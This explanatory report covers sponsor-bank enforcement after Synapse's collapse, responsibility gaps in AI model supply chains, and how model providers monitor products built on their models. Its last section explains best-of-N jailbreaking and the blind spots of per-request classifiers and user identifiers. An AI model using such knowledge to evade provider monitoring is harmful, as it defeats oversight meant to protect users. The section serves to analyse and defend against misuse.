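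Evolve's order required less on this point. Before leaving a partner, the bank had to analyse the effect on its own liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals and other payments, and give the analysis to its supervisors. This protects the bank from suddenly losing a large share of its deposits. The clause does not mention whether the app's customers would be able to get their money, which is surprising because many of Evolve's customers could not get theirs when the order took effect.

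Both regulators also worried about how much the banks depended on their partners for funding. Evolve had to find deposits elsewhere, and Lineage had to work out how it would replace its partners' deposits and what that would cost. The FDIC told Lineage to hold capital of at least 12.5 percent of its assets on one measure and 16 percent on another, compared with the usual "well capitalised" thresholds of 5 and 10 percent. Extra capital helps a bank absorb losses, but it would not have helped anyone work out whose money was in a pooled account.

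### The orders were mostly not a response to Synapse

The Federal Reserve (2024) said when it announced the Evolve order that the action was independent of Synapse's bankruptcy. The order's contents support this, even though its date makes it look like a reaction to the freeze. It cites examination reports of 11 August 2023, 30 August 2023 and 10 January 2024, all from before the bankruptcy, and it never mentions Synapse. The Federal Reserve may still have written some of the wording, such as the reference to business disruption, with Synapse in mind.

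Lineage's case probably began even earlier. Its order counts only capital raised after 23 January 2023, which suggests that the FDIC's concerns went back to about that date and so also predated the 2023 guidance. That same month, Lineage wrote in a blog post that Synapse and another middleware company, Synctera, had helped it "tap into the market with great success" and that it looked forward to expanding, Banking Dive reported.

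Other sponsor banks received orders in the same period. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Enters into Consent Order with Fintech Focused Bank* describes a 2023 order requiring Cross River to give the FDIC lists of its credit products and the partners offering them. Cross River could add to either list only if it first notified the FDIC and the agency did not object. The Paypers' *Piermont and Sutton banks face FDIC consent orders* reports orders against two more banks in early 2024. The FDIC alleged that Piermont had broken the Bank Secrecy Act and consumer laws on electronic transfers and savings accounts, according to JD Supra's *FDIC Issues Orders Against Two More Banks Over Fintech Partnerships*. PYMNTS's *Thread Bank Responds to FDIC Enforcement Action* reports a fourth order, which was unusual because it explicitly named Thread Bank's banking-as-a-service programme.

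| Bank | Regulator and date | Main concern | Before or after Synapse's bankruptcy filing (22 April 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross River | FDIC, 2023 | Fair lending, including loans offered through partners | Before |
| Lineage | FDIC, January 2024 | Oversight of partners | Before |
| Sutton | FDIC, early 2024 | Oversight of partners; money-laundering controls | Before |
| Piermont | FDIC, early 2024 | Internal controls; money laundering; consumer law | Before |
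| Thread | FDIC, May 2024 | Oversight of partners | After, by a month |
| Evolve | Federal Reserve and Arkansas, June 2024 | Oversight of partners; money laundering; consumer compliance | After, but based on earlier examinations |

Thread's order came only ten days after the freeze. Evolve's came ten months after the first examination report it cites, so the FDIC is unlikely to have examined Thread, drafted an order and obtained the bank's consent in ten days.

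Regulatory pressure may also have contributed to Synapse's failure. An order that makes partnerships more expensive gives a bank a reason to end them, and the middleware company then loses revenue. Lineage ended its contract with Synapse less than two months after its order took effect, and Synapse filed for bankruptcy the following month. But Lineage had also found misplaced customer money the previous autumn, which gave it a separate reason to leave, so the timing does not show that regulatory pressure caused the bankruptcy.

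In August 2023, nine months before Evolve's customers lost access to their accounts, examiners' reports identified serious weaknesses in how the bank managed its partners. The CFPB alleges that by September Evolve knew it was tens of millions of dollars short. Banks must generally keep examination reports confidential, so Evolve's customers and the apps that used it had no way to learn what examiners had found. A public warning might have led some of them to leave in time, but it might also have set off a rush of withdrawals that the bank could not meet.

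### What changed after the orders

The clearest before-and-after figures are for Lineage. Its assets grew from $27 million in 2020 to $290 million in 2023, then fell about 26% to $214 million by the third quarter of 2024, the year of the order, according to American Banker's *Former BaaS bank cited again by regulators*. The order, the end of the Synapse contract and the freeze all happened within four months, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop the order caused.

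Lineage faced further regulatory action after leaving the business. In late 2024 the Federal Reserve reached an agreement with its parent company that dealt partly with preserving capital. PYMNTS's *Fed Issues Action Against Lineage Financial Separate from Synapse Case* distinguishes this action from the bankruptcy. PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* describes another FDIC order, which Lineage agreed to in June 2026. That order covers earnings, capital and funding, including a plan to reduce the bank's exposure to changes in interest rates, but does not cover partner oversight.

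The 2024 order may have worked, since partner oversight no longer appears among the FDIC's complaints. Or that complaint may have disappeared because the bank had few partners left to oversee, and it then struggled to earn money without them. Both may be true. A small bank that has grown more than tenfold through partnerships can't easily give them up without damaging its income.

Some other banks also left banking-as-a-service. Wang (2024) reported for S&P Global that Mode Eleven had agreed to leave before it received its own order. An exit by agreement gives a bank time to move its customers elsewhere. Counting orders understates how much regulators changed, because some of the regulators' pressure worked before they issued any order.

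The cost of compliance probably encouraged small banks to leave. Evolve had to commission four independent reviews, covering its consumer compliance, anti-money-laundering programme, monitoring software and past wire transfers. Lineage had to hire outsiders to assess its partners, check its oversight programme each year and review its largest partner account. A bank with dozens of partners can spread these costs, but one with only a few may no longer earn enough in fees to justify them.

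It is much harder to tell whether customers became safer. Nobody has published figures on how many sponsor banks reliably reconcile their pooled accounts, now or before the orders, and the plans that banks submit to their supervisors are generally confidential. A bank that leaves the business no longer puts customers' money at risk in this way, but its apps may move to another bank that keeps track of the money no better.

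The orders made banks do more to prevent and monitor harm and were very specific about reporting suspicious transactions, but they did almost nothing about the remaining one of the four duties, paying. Neither Evolve nor Lineage had to pay a fine or compensate customers under its order, and according to JD Supra, the orders against Piermont and Sutton imposed no penalties either. Holding a bank responsible in this sense means its regulator can make it fix its procedures, but a customer whose money is missing still has to go to court or wait for help from the CFPB.

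### A direct rule on customer records

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule that dealt more directly with Synapse's failure. It covered custodial accounts, which hold money on behalf of other people, including the pooled accounts behind finance apps. A bank would have to make sure someone recorded each person's share and reconciled the records every day. If another company kept the records, the bank would need an independent check of their accuracy and continuous access to them, even if that company went bankrupt.

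Daily checks make missing money easier to trace. If a pooled account's records matched yesterday and don't today, investigators have only one day of transactions to search for the source of the shortage, whereas they may have to search a full year if nobody has checked the account for that long. Continuous access would also have let Evolve keep seeing customers' balances after it lost Synapse's dashboard.

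Daily checks at each bank would not have caught every problem. One bank's records could balance because Synapse's ledger had reassigned some of its customers to another bank. Catching this would have required comparing the banks' records with one another, which no single bank in the chain could do.

The FDIC's 2024 proposal had not become a final rule a year after it was published, so it bound no one. The Evolve order dealt with the same weakness but bound only Evolve.

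### Regulators changed direction in 2026

The first change of 2026 came in April, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced their long-standing guidance on the statistical models banks use to predict, for example, which borrowers will fail to repay. Regulators expect banks to check that these models work, and the new guidance ties the amount of checking to a model's complexity and importance. For models bought from other companies, banks still need validation and continuing monitoring, and must document any changes they make, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

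This guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies considered them "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented foundation model therefore has to rely on its general risk controls and the third-party rules. The bank is then the deployer and the model provider is its supplier, the reverse of its position as a sponsor bank, but it answers to its regulator in both cases. A regulator can make a bank demand information from an app that depends on the bank's charter, but a small bank has much less leverage over a large model provider.

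Both banks and their financial technology partners pressed for changes to the third-party rules. In May the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) presented joint recommendations from the association, a community bankers' association and two organisations representing or setting standards for financial technology companies. An executive order the same month directed federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers facing such companies.

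On 27 August the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that defines the "unsafe or unsound" practices that can justify enforcement and limits when examiners can issue formal warnings. Examiners are to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The OCC revised its internal manuals to match, according to ICBA's *OCC announces additional updates focusing on material risks* (2026).

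Such a rule may make it harder for the FDIC to issue an order like the one against Lineage. The FDIC based that order on alleged unsafe or unsound practices in how the bank managed its partners, and much of the order requires better procedures and documentation. To justify it now, the FDIC might have to show that the weak procedures threatened the bank's finances. The FDIC can still act on breaches of specific laws, including the Bank Secrecy Act. The Federal Reserve did not join the August rule, so the rule would not directly affect banks the Fed supervises, such as Evolve.

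The change is defensible because an examiner who criticises every missing document can push a bank to produce paperwork instead of looking for real danger, and long checklists are hardest on the smallest banks. But Synapse's customers needed someone to insist on good records before anyone could prove a loss, because bad documentation may be the first visible sign that money is missing from a pooled account.

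Two weeks later, on 11 September, the three banking agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing the 2023 guidance itself. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two versions. The proposal would keep the central rule that a bank is liable for what its partners do when they carry out regulated banking activities. It would change how much oversight regulators expect and how readily examiners accept a bank's own judgment.

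The agencies acknowledged that some readers had taken the 2023 guidance as a warning against newer companies. Under the proposal, a bank could take on a partner with a short track record, or one that would not allow site visits, if it decided other factors made up for this. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify action against the bank. Some commenters on the earlier draft wanted banks to be able to accept a risk openly instead of fully vetting the partner. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC did not make this central to the 2023 guidance, but deciding which risks to accept is one of the four main components of the new proposal.

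Banks could also share vetting through a consortium or rely partly on a standard-setting body. Lucy (2026) reports in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* that the FDIC is in early talks about a body that would certify technology suppliers.

The proposal would replace the category of "critical activities" with "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship would be higher-risk if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of law or had a material likelihood of doing material harm to the bank's finances. Morrison Foerster expects many relationships that banks now treat as critical to qualify as higher-risk. But the 2023 definition also covered activities with "significant customer impacts", and the new one, as the firm describes it, has no separate test for harm to customers.

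That omission could matter in a case like Synapse's, where customers suffered although no partner bank failed. Under the proposed definition, customers' losses alone would not be enough for a bank in Evolve's position to classify the middleware company as higher-risk. The bank could still do so on the grounds that losing the records might cause it to break the law.

The agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in place until they adopt a final version of the new guidance. The new guidance would not be binding either, so a bank that loses track of its customers' money would still have to answer under banking law, even if the guidance had led it to think little oversight was enough.

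## Why does responsibility weaken as layers are added?

Evolve remained answerable to its regulators for work it had left to Synapse, yet it could not say whose money it held. Philosophers, sociologists, computer scientists and economists have studied why responsibility weakens when several parties share a job, mostly without banks or rented language models in mind. Some of their explanations concern blame after a harm, and others concern how much care companies take beforehand. A court may assign blame years later, when it is too late to take the missing precaution.

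### Many hands

This difficulty is usually called "the problem of many hands", a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. He thought the usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility. Blaming whoever is in charge may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming the whole organisation treats its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

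According to Thompson's later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, by action or omission, and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Suppose the clinic's chat assistant wrongly tells the patient that two medicines are safe together. The model made a rare mistake, the wrapper company had deleted a standard warning to keep answers short, and the clinic had left an outdated leaflet in the system. If any one of these had been different, the patient would have been warned. All three companies therefore helped cause the failure, but each can plead ignorance because none knew what the others had done.

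Thompson would not accept that plea easily. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible for it, only that mistakes of that kind were probable, and any wrapper company should expect some customers to forget to update their documents. He also rejects the excuse that "someone else would have" done the same thing. A model provider could use this excuse for selling to a careless customer who would otherwise have rented from a competitor. But the competitor could use it too, so accepting it from one company would mean accepting it from all of them.

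Thompson thinks some blame can be left over even after everyone has taken their share, because several small faults can combine into a harm far larger than any of them. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that he and others are too quick to declare such gaps, which they think result mainly from the method of analysis. They may be right in principle, but dividing up the blame in practice requires records of who did what, and those records were missing in the Synapse case.

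A company can sometimes be made to pay before it is clear who was to blame. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) discusses the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. The US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims, although four years later investigators and courts had still not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible for the spill. This approach depends on finding a company that can afford to pay, as BP could.

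Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the argument into computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers to accountability she identified. Besides many hands, they are these: developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The excuse about bugs is especially convenient for providers of language models. They can truthfully say that every model makes some mistakes, which makes it harder to show that better testing would have prevented a particular one.

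Thompson's officials at least worked for the same government, so somebody had authority over them all, but the provider, wrapper company and clinic have no common superior.

### Modular work

Software engineers usually build large programs from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) studied how this way of working affects engineers' sense of responsibility by interviewing 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors.

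The participants generally accepted that AI could do harm, but almost always saw preventing it as someone else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. Another assembled machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not think dealing with biased translations was his job, because the next engineer would know about bias and the "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service.

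People closer to the users also passed responsibility on. A technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was relieved that program managers acted as a "buffer" between him and the users. These engineers worked on different products, but if they had worked on the same one, each could have left the same problem to a colleague who did not think it was his either.

Employers often reinforced this attitude. One engineer said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, and some teams handed their ethics assessments to contractors. Growth made matters worse. Staff at the virtual reality company had met most of its customers in person, but the technical lead said they could not keep doing this as the company grew.

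The study shows how these engineers thought about their work, but it doesn't show whether modular products do more harm. Widder and Nafus recruited participants partly through existing contacts, and all but one of the participants were men. They published the first version in September 2022, before the boom in products built on rented language models. Still, a wrapper company has at least as much reason as these engineers to regard the model as someone else's responsibility, because the company cannot inspect or change most of the model.

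Some participants did look beyond their own module, often because they feared for their reputation. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that a customer was using its software unethically. Another team, whose software finds faces in images, removed tools that would have made it easy to turn the software into a system for identifying people. Concern for reputation may restrain a model provider less if end users never see its name.

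### Limited sight along the chain

Even a company that wants to know what happens elsewhere in the chain may be unable to find out. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away.

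For example, *Position is Power* (2025) points out that several companies in a chain can add their own system prompts to a model, and each can see only the ones it added. If a cloud host's instructions make the clinic's assistant too reassuring, the wrapper company may look for the fault in the model instead.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that dividing knowledge and control among companies undermines risk assessment, which many AI laws and policies rely on. A proper assessment requires knowing both how the provider built the model and how the deployer uses it, but each company usually knows only its own part. In many cases, they conclude, no company knows or controls enough to assess the whole risk reliably. An assessment can also go out of date when the provider updates the model, and the deployer may not notice the update or be able to repeat the assessment.

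Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the company that uses the finished system may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential for commercial reasons, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' technologies work together. A legal duty to disclose would help when a supplier withholds information, but not when nobody has noticed the risk. The only way to find a risk that comes from combining technologies is to test them together.

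Cobbe and colleagues do not think the poor visibility and blurred responsibility are entirely accidental. A provider has many customers and depends little on any one of them, while each customer may depend heavily on the provider. The provider can therefore set terms that let it keep control of the technology while leaving the customer responsible for the results. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that "know your customer" checks, common in finance, would help providers learn what customers intend to do, but would let providers see only one or two steps further along the supply chain. The FDIC's order required Lineage to look about that far by vetting the bank's partners' partners.

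The argument is conceptual and isn't based on measurements of how much any provider could see. If a provider can learn a good deal about a product from the requests it receives, it may see more than the argument implies.

### A company too small to pay

Poor visibility would be less of a problem if companies always had to pay for the harm they caused, because they would then have a reason to find out about the danger. But some companies cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell modelled companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such companies are at least partly judgment-proof, so they have less reason to be careful.

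For a company that cares only about its average costs, a simple version of the model says that it chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · min(A, H)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, A is the company's assets and H is the harm. The company would pay min(A, H), the smaller of the two, because it cannot pay more than it has. Society would prefer the company to minimise x + p(x) · H, which counts the whole harm. The two formulas differ only when the company can't pay in full.

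Suppose a wrapper company has $20 million in assets and its product has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $0.4 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. Expected harm would fall from $1 million to $0.2 million, so society would gain $0.8 million, twice the cost of the precaution. But the company can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected payment would fall only from $0.2 million to $0.04 million. It would spend $0.4 million to save $0.16 million, so it does not take the precaution. With these numbers, the precaution saves a company more than it costs only if the company has more than $50 million in assets.

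The same shortfall also affects whether the company launches the product. Without the precaution, the company expects to pay $0.2 million in damages, so it will launch any product that it expects to earn more than that, even though the expected harm is $1 million.

Adding a layer can remove the incentive to take a precaution, even if the technology stays the same. A single company with $1 billion that trained the model and ran the product would take the precaution. If it instead rents the model to a separate company with $20 million, and only the smaller company is liable, neither has a financial reason to take it. Synapse is an extreme case of a middleman with almost no assets left to lose.

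The formula leaves out other reasons to be careful, including conscience, regulators and the fear of losing customers. It can also understate what a promising startup could lose if A includes only its current money and not the value of its future business. The formula fits best when a company has few assets and poor prospects, or when its owners can take their money out before anyone sues.

### Trusting someone else's check

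Two companies checking for the same danger should be safer than one. Suppose the provider's safeguards catch 90 percent of dangerous medical answers, and the wrapper company's filter independently catches 90 percent of whatever reaches it. Of 1,000 dangerous answers, 100 get past the provider and 10 get past both. If the wrapper company switches off its filter because it trusts the provider, all 100 get through.

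Switching off its filter can look sensible to the wrapper company. The filter would catch 900 of the 1,000 answers on its own, but it catches only 90 behind the provider's safeguards, for the same running cost. The provider can make the same calculation about its safeguards if it believes that customers filter their own products. If both stop checking, all 1,000 answers reach patients.

The 1 percent figure also assumes that the two checks fail on different answers. If the wrapper company filters answers with the same model that wrote them, the filter may miss many of the model's mistakes. In the worst case, the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

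Thompson writes that "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it", but it is unclear how often companies drop a check for this reason. The translation engineer in Widder and Nafus's study is a close example. He expected the next person to handle bias, but Widder and Nafus did not follow his work to see whether anyone did.

### When layers can make a product safer

A longer chain is not necessarily more dangerous. A provider can hire safety specialists and spread their cost over thousands of products, which the clinic could not do. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a flaw in a shared service passes to every product that uses it, but a repair can spread the same way.

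The evidence from ordinary software is mixed. Widder and Nafus cite research suggesting that modular programs may need fewer repairs and be easier to fix. They also cite research in which too many small modules caused problems, which some researchers blamed on errors where the modules connect. This suggests that specialisation helps most when a danger lies within one company's part of the product, and less when it comes from how the parts fit together, unless some company has the job of testing the whole.

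Clear rules can also restore the incentive to be careful. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the provider could correct a common error about medicines for $0.1 million, the wrapper company could filter it out for $0.4 million, and the clinic would have to spend $2 million on staff to review every answer. On Calabresi's principle, the provider should bear the cost of that error, even though the patient read it on the clinic's website. But the clinic should bear the cost of leaving an outdated leaflet in place, because it can replace the leaflet almost for free. Different companies in the chain can therefore be responsible for different errors.

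Reed and colleagues propose a broader test, under which responsibility would depend on each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. These factors can point to different companies, since a provider may have the most control over a model but know little about a particular product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that how a provider releases its model also matters. A provider can correct a model it runs itself for everyone, but it cannot recall copies that other companies have downloaded.

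Which company the law holds liable would matter less if companies could bargain cheaply and all of them could pay damages. A wrapper company that was liable for the error about medicines could pay the provider to correct it, since that would cost less than a filter. But small customers usually cannot negotiate such a deal with a large provider. A contract also cannot make a company able to pay more than it has. If a company with $20 million promises to cover its supplier's losses, the promise is worth at most $20 million.

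Calabresi's principle is therefore not enough when the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply cannot pay the damages. One solution is joint liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any of the companies responsible. In the example of the $100 million harm, suppose the wrapper company pays its $20 million and a wealthy provider pays the other $80 million. The precaution would cut the provider's expected payment from $0.8 million to $0.16 million, a saving of $0.64 million, so the provider would be willing to spend $0.4 million on the precaution or to insist that the wrapper company take it.

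According to Shavell, this works only if the additional company has assets of its own at stake and can control what the risky company does. A provider with plenty of money but no influence over the wrapper company's product would pay more often without making anyone safer. It might then charge every customer more, or refuse to serve small ones.

The legal standard also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. According to a review on Jotwell, some people argue for strict liability for algorithmic systems because it is hard to find who was at fault when many parties are involved. But Shavell's model gives a reason to prefer negligence when companies are short of money. Taking proper care frees a company from liability under negligence, but only makes a payment less likely under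 strict liability. A company with $45 million would take the precaution under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, provided that courts can tell whether it did.

The table compares these rules with compulsory insurance for the same $100 million harm and $0.4 million precaution. It assumes the insurer covers the whole harm and charges exactly the expected cost of claims.

| Company and rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Does the company act? |
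|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million, strict liability | $1.00 million | $0.60 million | Yes |
| $45 million, strict liability | $0.45 million | $0.49 million | No |
| $45 million, negligence | $0.45 million | $0.40 million | Yes |
| $20 million, strict liability | $0.20 million | $0.44 million | No |
| $20 million, negligence | $0.20 million | $0.40 million | No |
| $20 million, strict liability, compulsory insurance, insurer can see precautions | $1.00 million | $0.60 million | Yes |
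| $20 million, strict liability, compulsory insurance, insurer cannot see precautions | $1.00 million | $1.40 million | No |

Insurance would ensure that victims were compensated in the last two cases, but it makes the company more careful only if the insurer can see the company's precautions and lower the premium in return. Insurers may find it easy to confirm that a wrapper company has installed a filter but much harder to judge whether the filter works.

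Few small companies would buy full insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they could never have paid anyway. A government could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) warns that this may keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a wrapper company might easily afford the $0.2 million of expected harm that remains after the precaution but be unable to raise $100 million.

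Regulators can also require the precaution directly, which works even if the company could never pay damages. But they have to know which precaution to require, and a company that follows the rules may still launch products whose expected harm exceeds their benefits. Thompson would add an overseer with the specific job of finding and correcting weaknesses in how an organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if those weaknesses go uncorrected. The overseer should be independent and knowledgeable, but the people who know an organisation best tend to be close to those who run it. In a chain of separate companies, no one has the authority to appoint such an overseer unless a contract or a law grants it.

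## What can a model provider see of the products built on its model?

A model provider that runs its own model receives the full text of every request a product sends. It usually doesn't know who the user is, how old they are or what they did with the answer. Many customers arrange for the provider to keep no copy of their requests, or use the model through a cloud company that doesn't pass the requests on. If a company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the provider sees nothing.

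Most of what is publicly known about this monitoring comes from the providers' and cloud hosts' own documents. These describe in detail what the companies collect, but contain little information about how much harm they catch.

### What each check reveals

A provider can see who pays for an ordinary API account, but not much about the product built with it. Providers look more closely at customers who want models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, according to its *Covered Models*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, vets security professionals through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Companies that use the programme in managed workspaces cannot extend their access to customers or third parties, according to OpenAI. The vetting therefore covers only the provider's direct customer.

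The provider can learn much more from the requests. In the clinic example, it receives the patient's question together with the wrapper company's system prompt and any passages from the clinic's leaflets. It can often work out what the product is for, and could notice that the wrapper company had told the model to leave out warnings. The provider therefore sees more than Cobbe and colleagues' argument about limited horizons might suggest. But it cannot see a filter that removes a warning after the reply has left the API, or a false notice on the clinic's page that a nurse checks every answer. If the product sends some requests to a competitor's model, each provider sees only part of the conversation.

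No staff could read all this text, so providers use classifiers, programs that score requests and replies for signs of particular dangers. OpenAI introduced one set of checks with GPT-5. If a customer's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning, and may eventually cut the customer off. It can also hold back a reply to a user it finds suspicious while it runs more checks.

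Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a product sends 500,000 requests a day and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones would flag about 509 requests, only nine of them dangerous. Somebody then has to review the flagged requests, preferably with more context than a single message.

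Classifiers also detect only what they are built to detect. Providers built this monitoring mainly to catch people who misuse a model, and it is much less suited to finding people the model has misled. OpenAI says it may currently block individual users over suspicious biology or chemistry requests, and the cloud hosts mostly describe checking for violations of their usage rules. A patient who asks about two medicines and gets a wrong answer has broken no rule, so this kind of classifier would probably not flag the exchange.

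By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may include prompts, replies and classifier results. Retention varies by feature. For example, OpenAI keeps no such logs for audio transcription, but for its conversation-storage feature it keeps them until the customer deletes them. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a burst of attacks but may be too short to investigate a family's complaint made three months after a conversation.

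Human reviewers see only a small part of the conversations a provider stores. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, employees cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These limits protect customers' privacy, but also mean that reviewers are unlikely to see harm that the automated systems miss.

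OpenAI also lets a wrapper company attach a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one end user, to each request. The company makes the code by hashing the user's email address or username, which means running it through a function that always gives the same output for the same input. OpenAI can then link one person's messages and block that person without blocking the product's other users, but the code does not reveal the person's name or age.

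OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but does not require them. Their usefulness also depends on how carefully the wrapper company manages them. A blocked user who opens a new account with another email address gets a new identifier, so OpenAI asks wrapper companies to prevent this. If a product uses several of OpenAI's APIs, the wrapper company must send the same identifier to each. Identifiers still depend on the wrapper company when another business forwards its requests to the model provider. Vercel's gateway, for example, lets an app attach an identifier for each end user, but the app has to supply it.

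*Safety best practices* also suggests that the wrapper company should normally require users to log in and should give them an easy way to report problems to a human. The wrapper company therefore tends to have the information that the provider lacks.

### An app with 50,000 users

Suppose a homework app has 50,000 users who each send ten messages a day, all through one API account. One of them, a 13-year-old girl, starts asking for diets instead of essay help, and the diets she asks for get stricter over several weeks. Each message could have come from an adult.

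If the app doesn't attach user identifiers, a 13-year-old girl's messages are scattered among the roughly 15 million that the provider receives from the app in a month. If the app does attach them, the provider can link her messages, and a classifier designed to detect eating disorders might flag the pattern. The provider still doesn't know her age unless she mentions it.

The app has the user's date of birth and an email from her father, who says she has stopped eating and is seeing a doctor. But the app deletes conversations after a day to protect its users' privacy, so it cannot check what the model told her.

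| Information | Provider | App |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversations | Yes, for up to 30 days | Yes, for one day |
| Number of requests | Yes | Yes |
| Which messages came from the same person | Only if the app sends identifiers | Yes, until it deletes them |
| The user's age | Only if she mentions it | Yes, if she entered it truthfully |
| Complaints | Only if the app passes them on | Yes |
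| What happened to her afterwards | No | Only if someone tells the app |

Neither company alone can tell whether the model's advice harmed a child. The provider may still have the advice in its logs but has no reason to look for it. The app, which no longer has a copy, would have to contact the provider and identify the child's messages before the logs expire.

The app could largely have avoided this by keeping the conversations longer, so that it could match them with her age and her father's email. Keeping logs longer would not have let the provider do the same, because the app never sent it a date of birth or the complaint. The provider's advantage is that it serves many apps. If its model gives dangerous diet advice in 20 of them, the provider may be able to recognise a fault in the model, while each app has only one strange case.

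### Why customers want providers to keep less

Some API customers can get approval for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated checks still examine each interaction as it happens, but OpenAI's staff cannot review the content later. The exception is images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI must report by law. Customers who choose zero retention become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content.

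Customers have good reasons not to want a provider to store their data. They send models medical records, financial data, business plans and unpublished research. Some must follow strict rules on who may read certain material, such as confidential legal advice or reports on drug safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. A wrapper company may also regard its system prompt as a trade secret and not want it stored by a provider that could sell a competing product. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission, but stored data could still leak.

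The safety argument for keeping logs is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either conversation alone might come from an honest security worker, but together they might suggest that someone is planning an attack.

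Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 1 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95 percent. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of requests cannot detect the repetition. It would also be poor at detecting a thief using a customer's stolen credentials, because a single request from the thief may look just like one from the customer.

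In June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using its most capable models, including for customers that previously had zero retention. Axios reported that the company expected the decision to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic probably believes in its reason for the change, since it accepted those risks. Still, neither its announcements nor OpenAI's give figures on how many attacks stored logs have caught, so it is hard to judge how much safety customers get for the privacy they give up.

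By September, both companies were working on a compromise in which the customer holds the logs and the provider's software searches them. Under Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store the logs in its own cloud account. Automated systems look for patterns over time and send any warnings directly to the customer's staff. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends full alerts to the customer. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

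Anthropic developed its version with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Regulators expect a sponsor bank to monitor its partners closely, but when banks rented a service themselves, they too wanted to keep their supplier from accessing their records.

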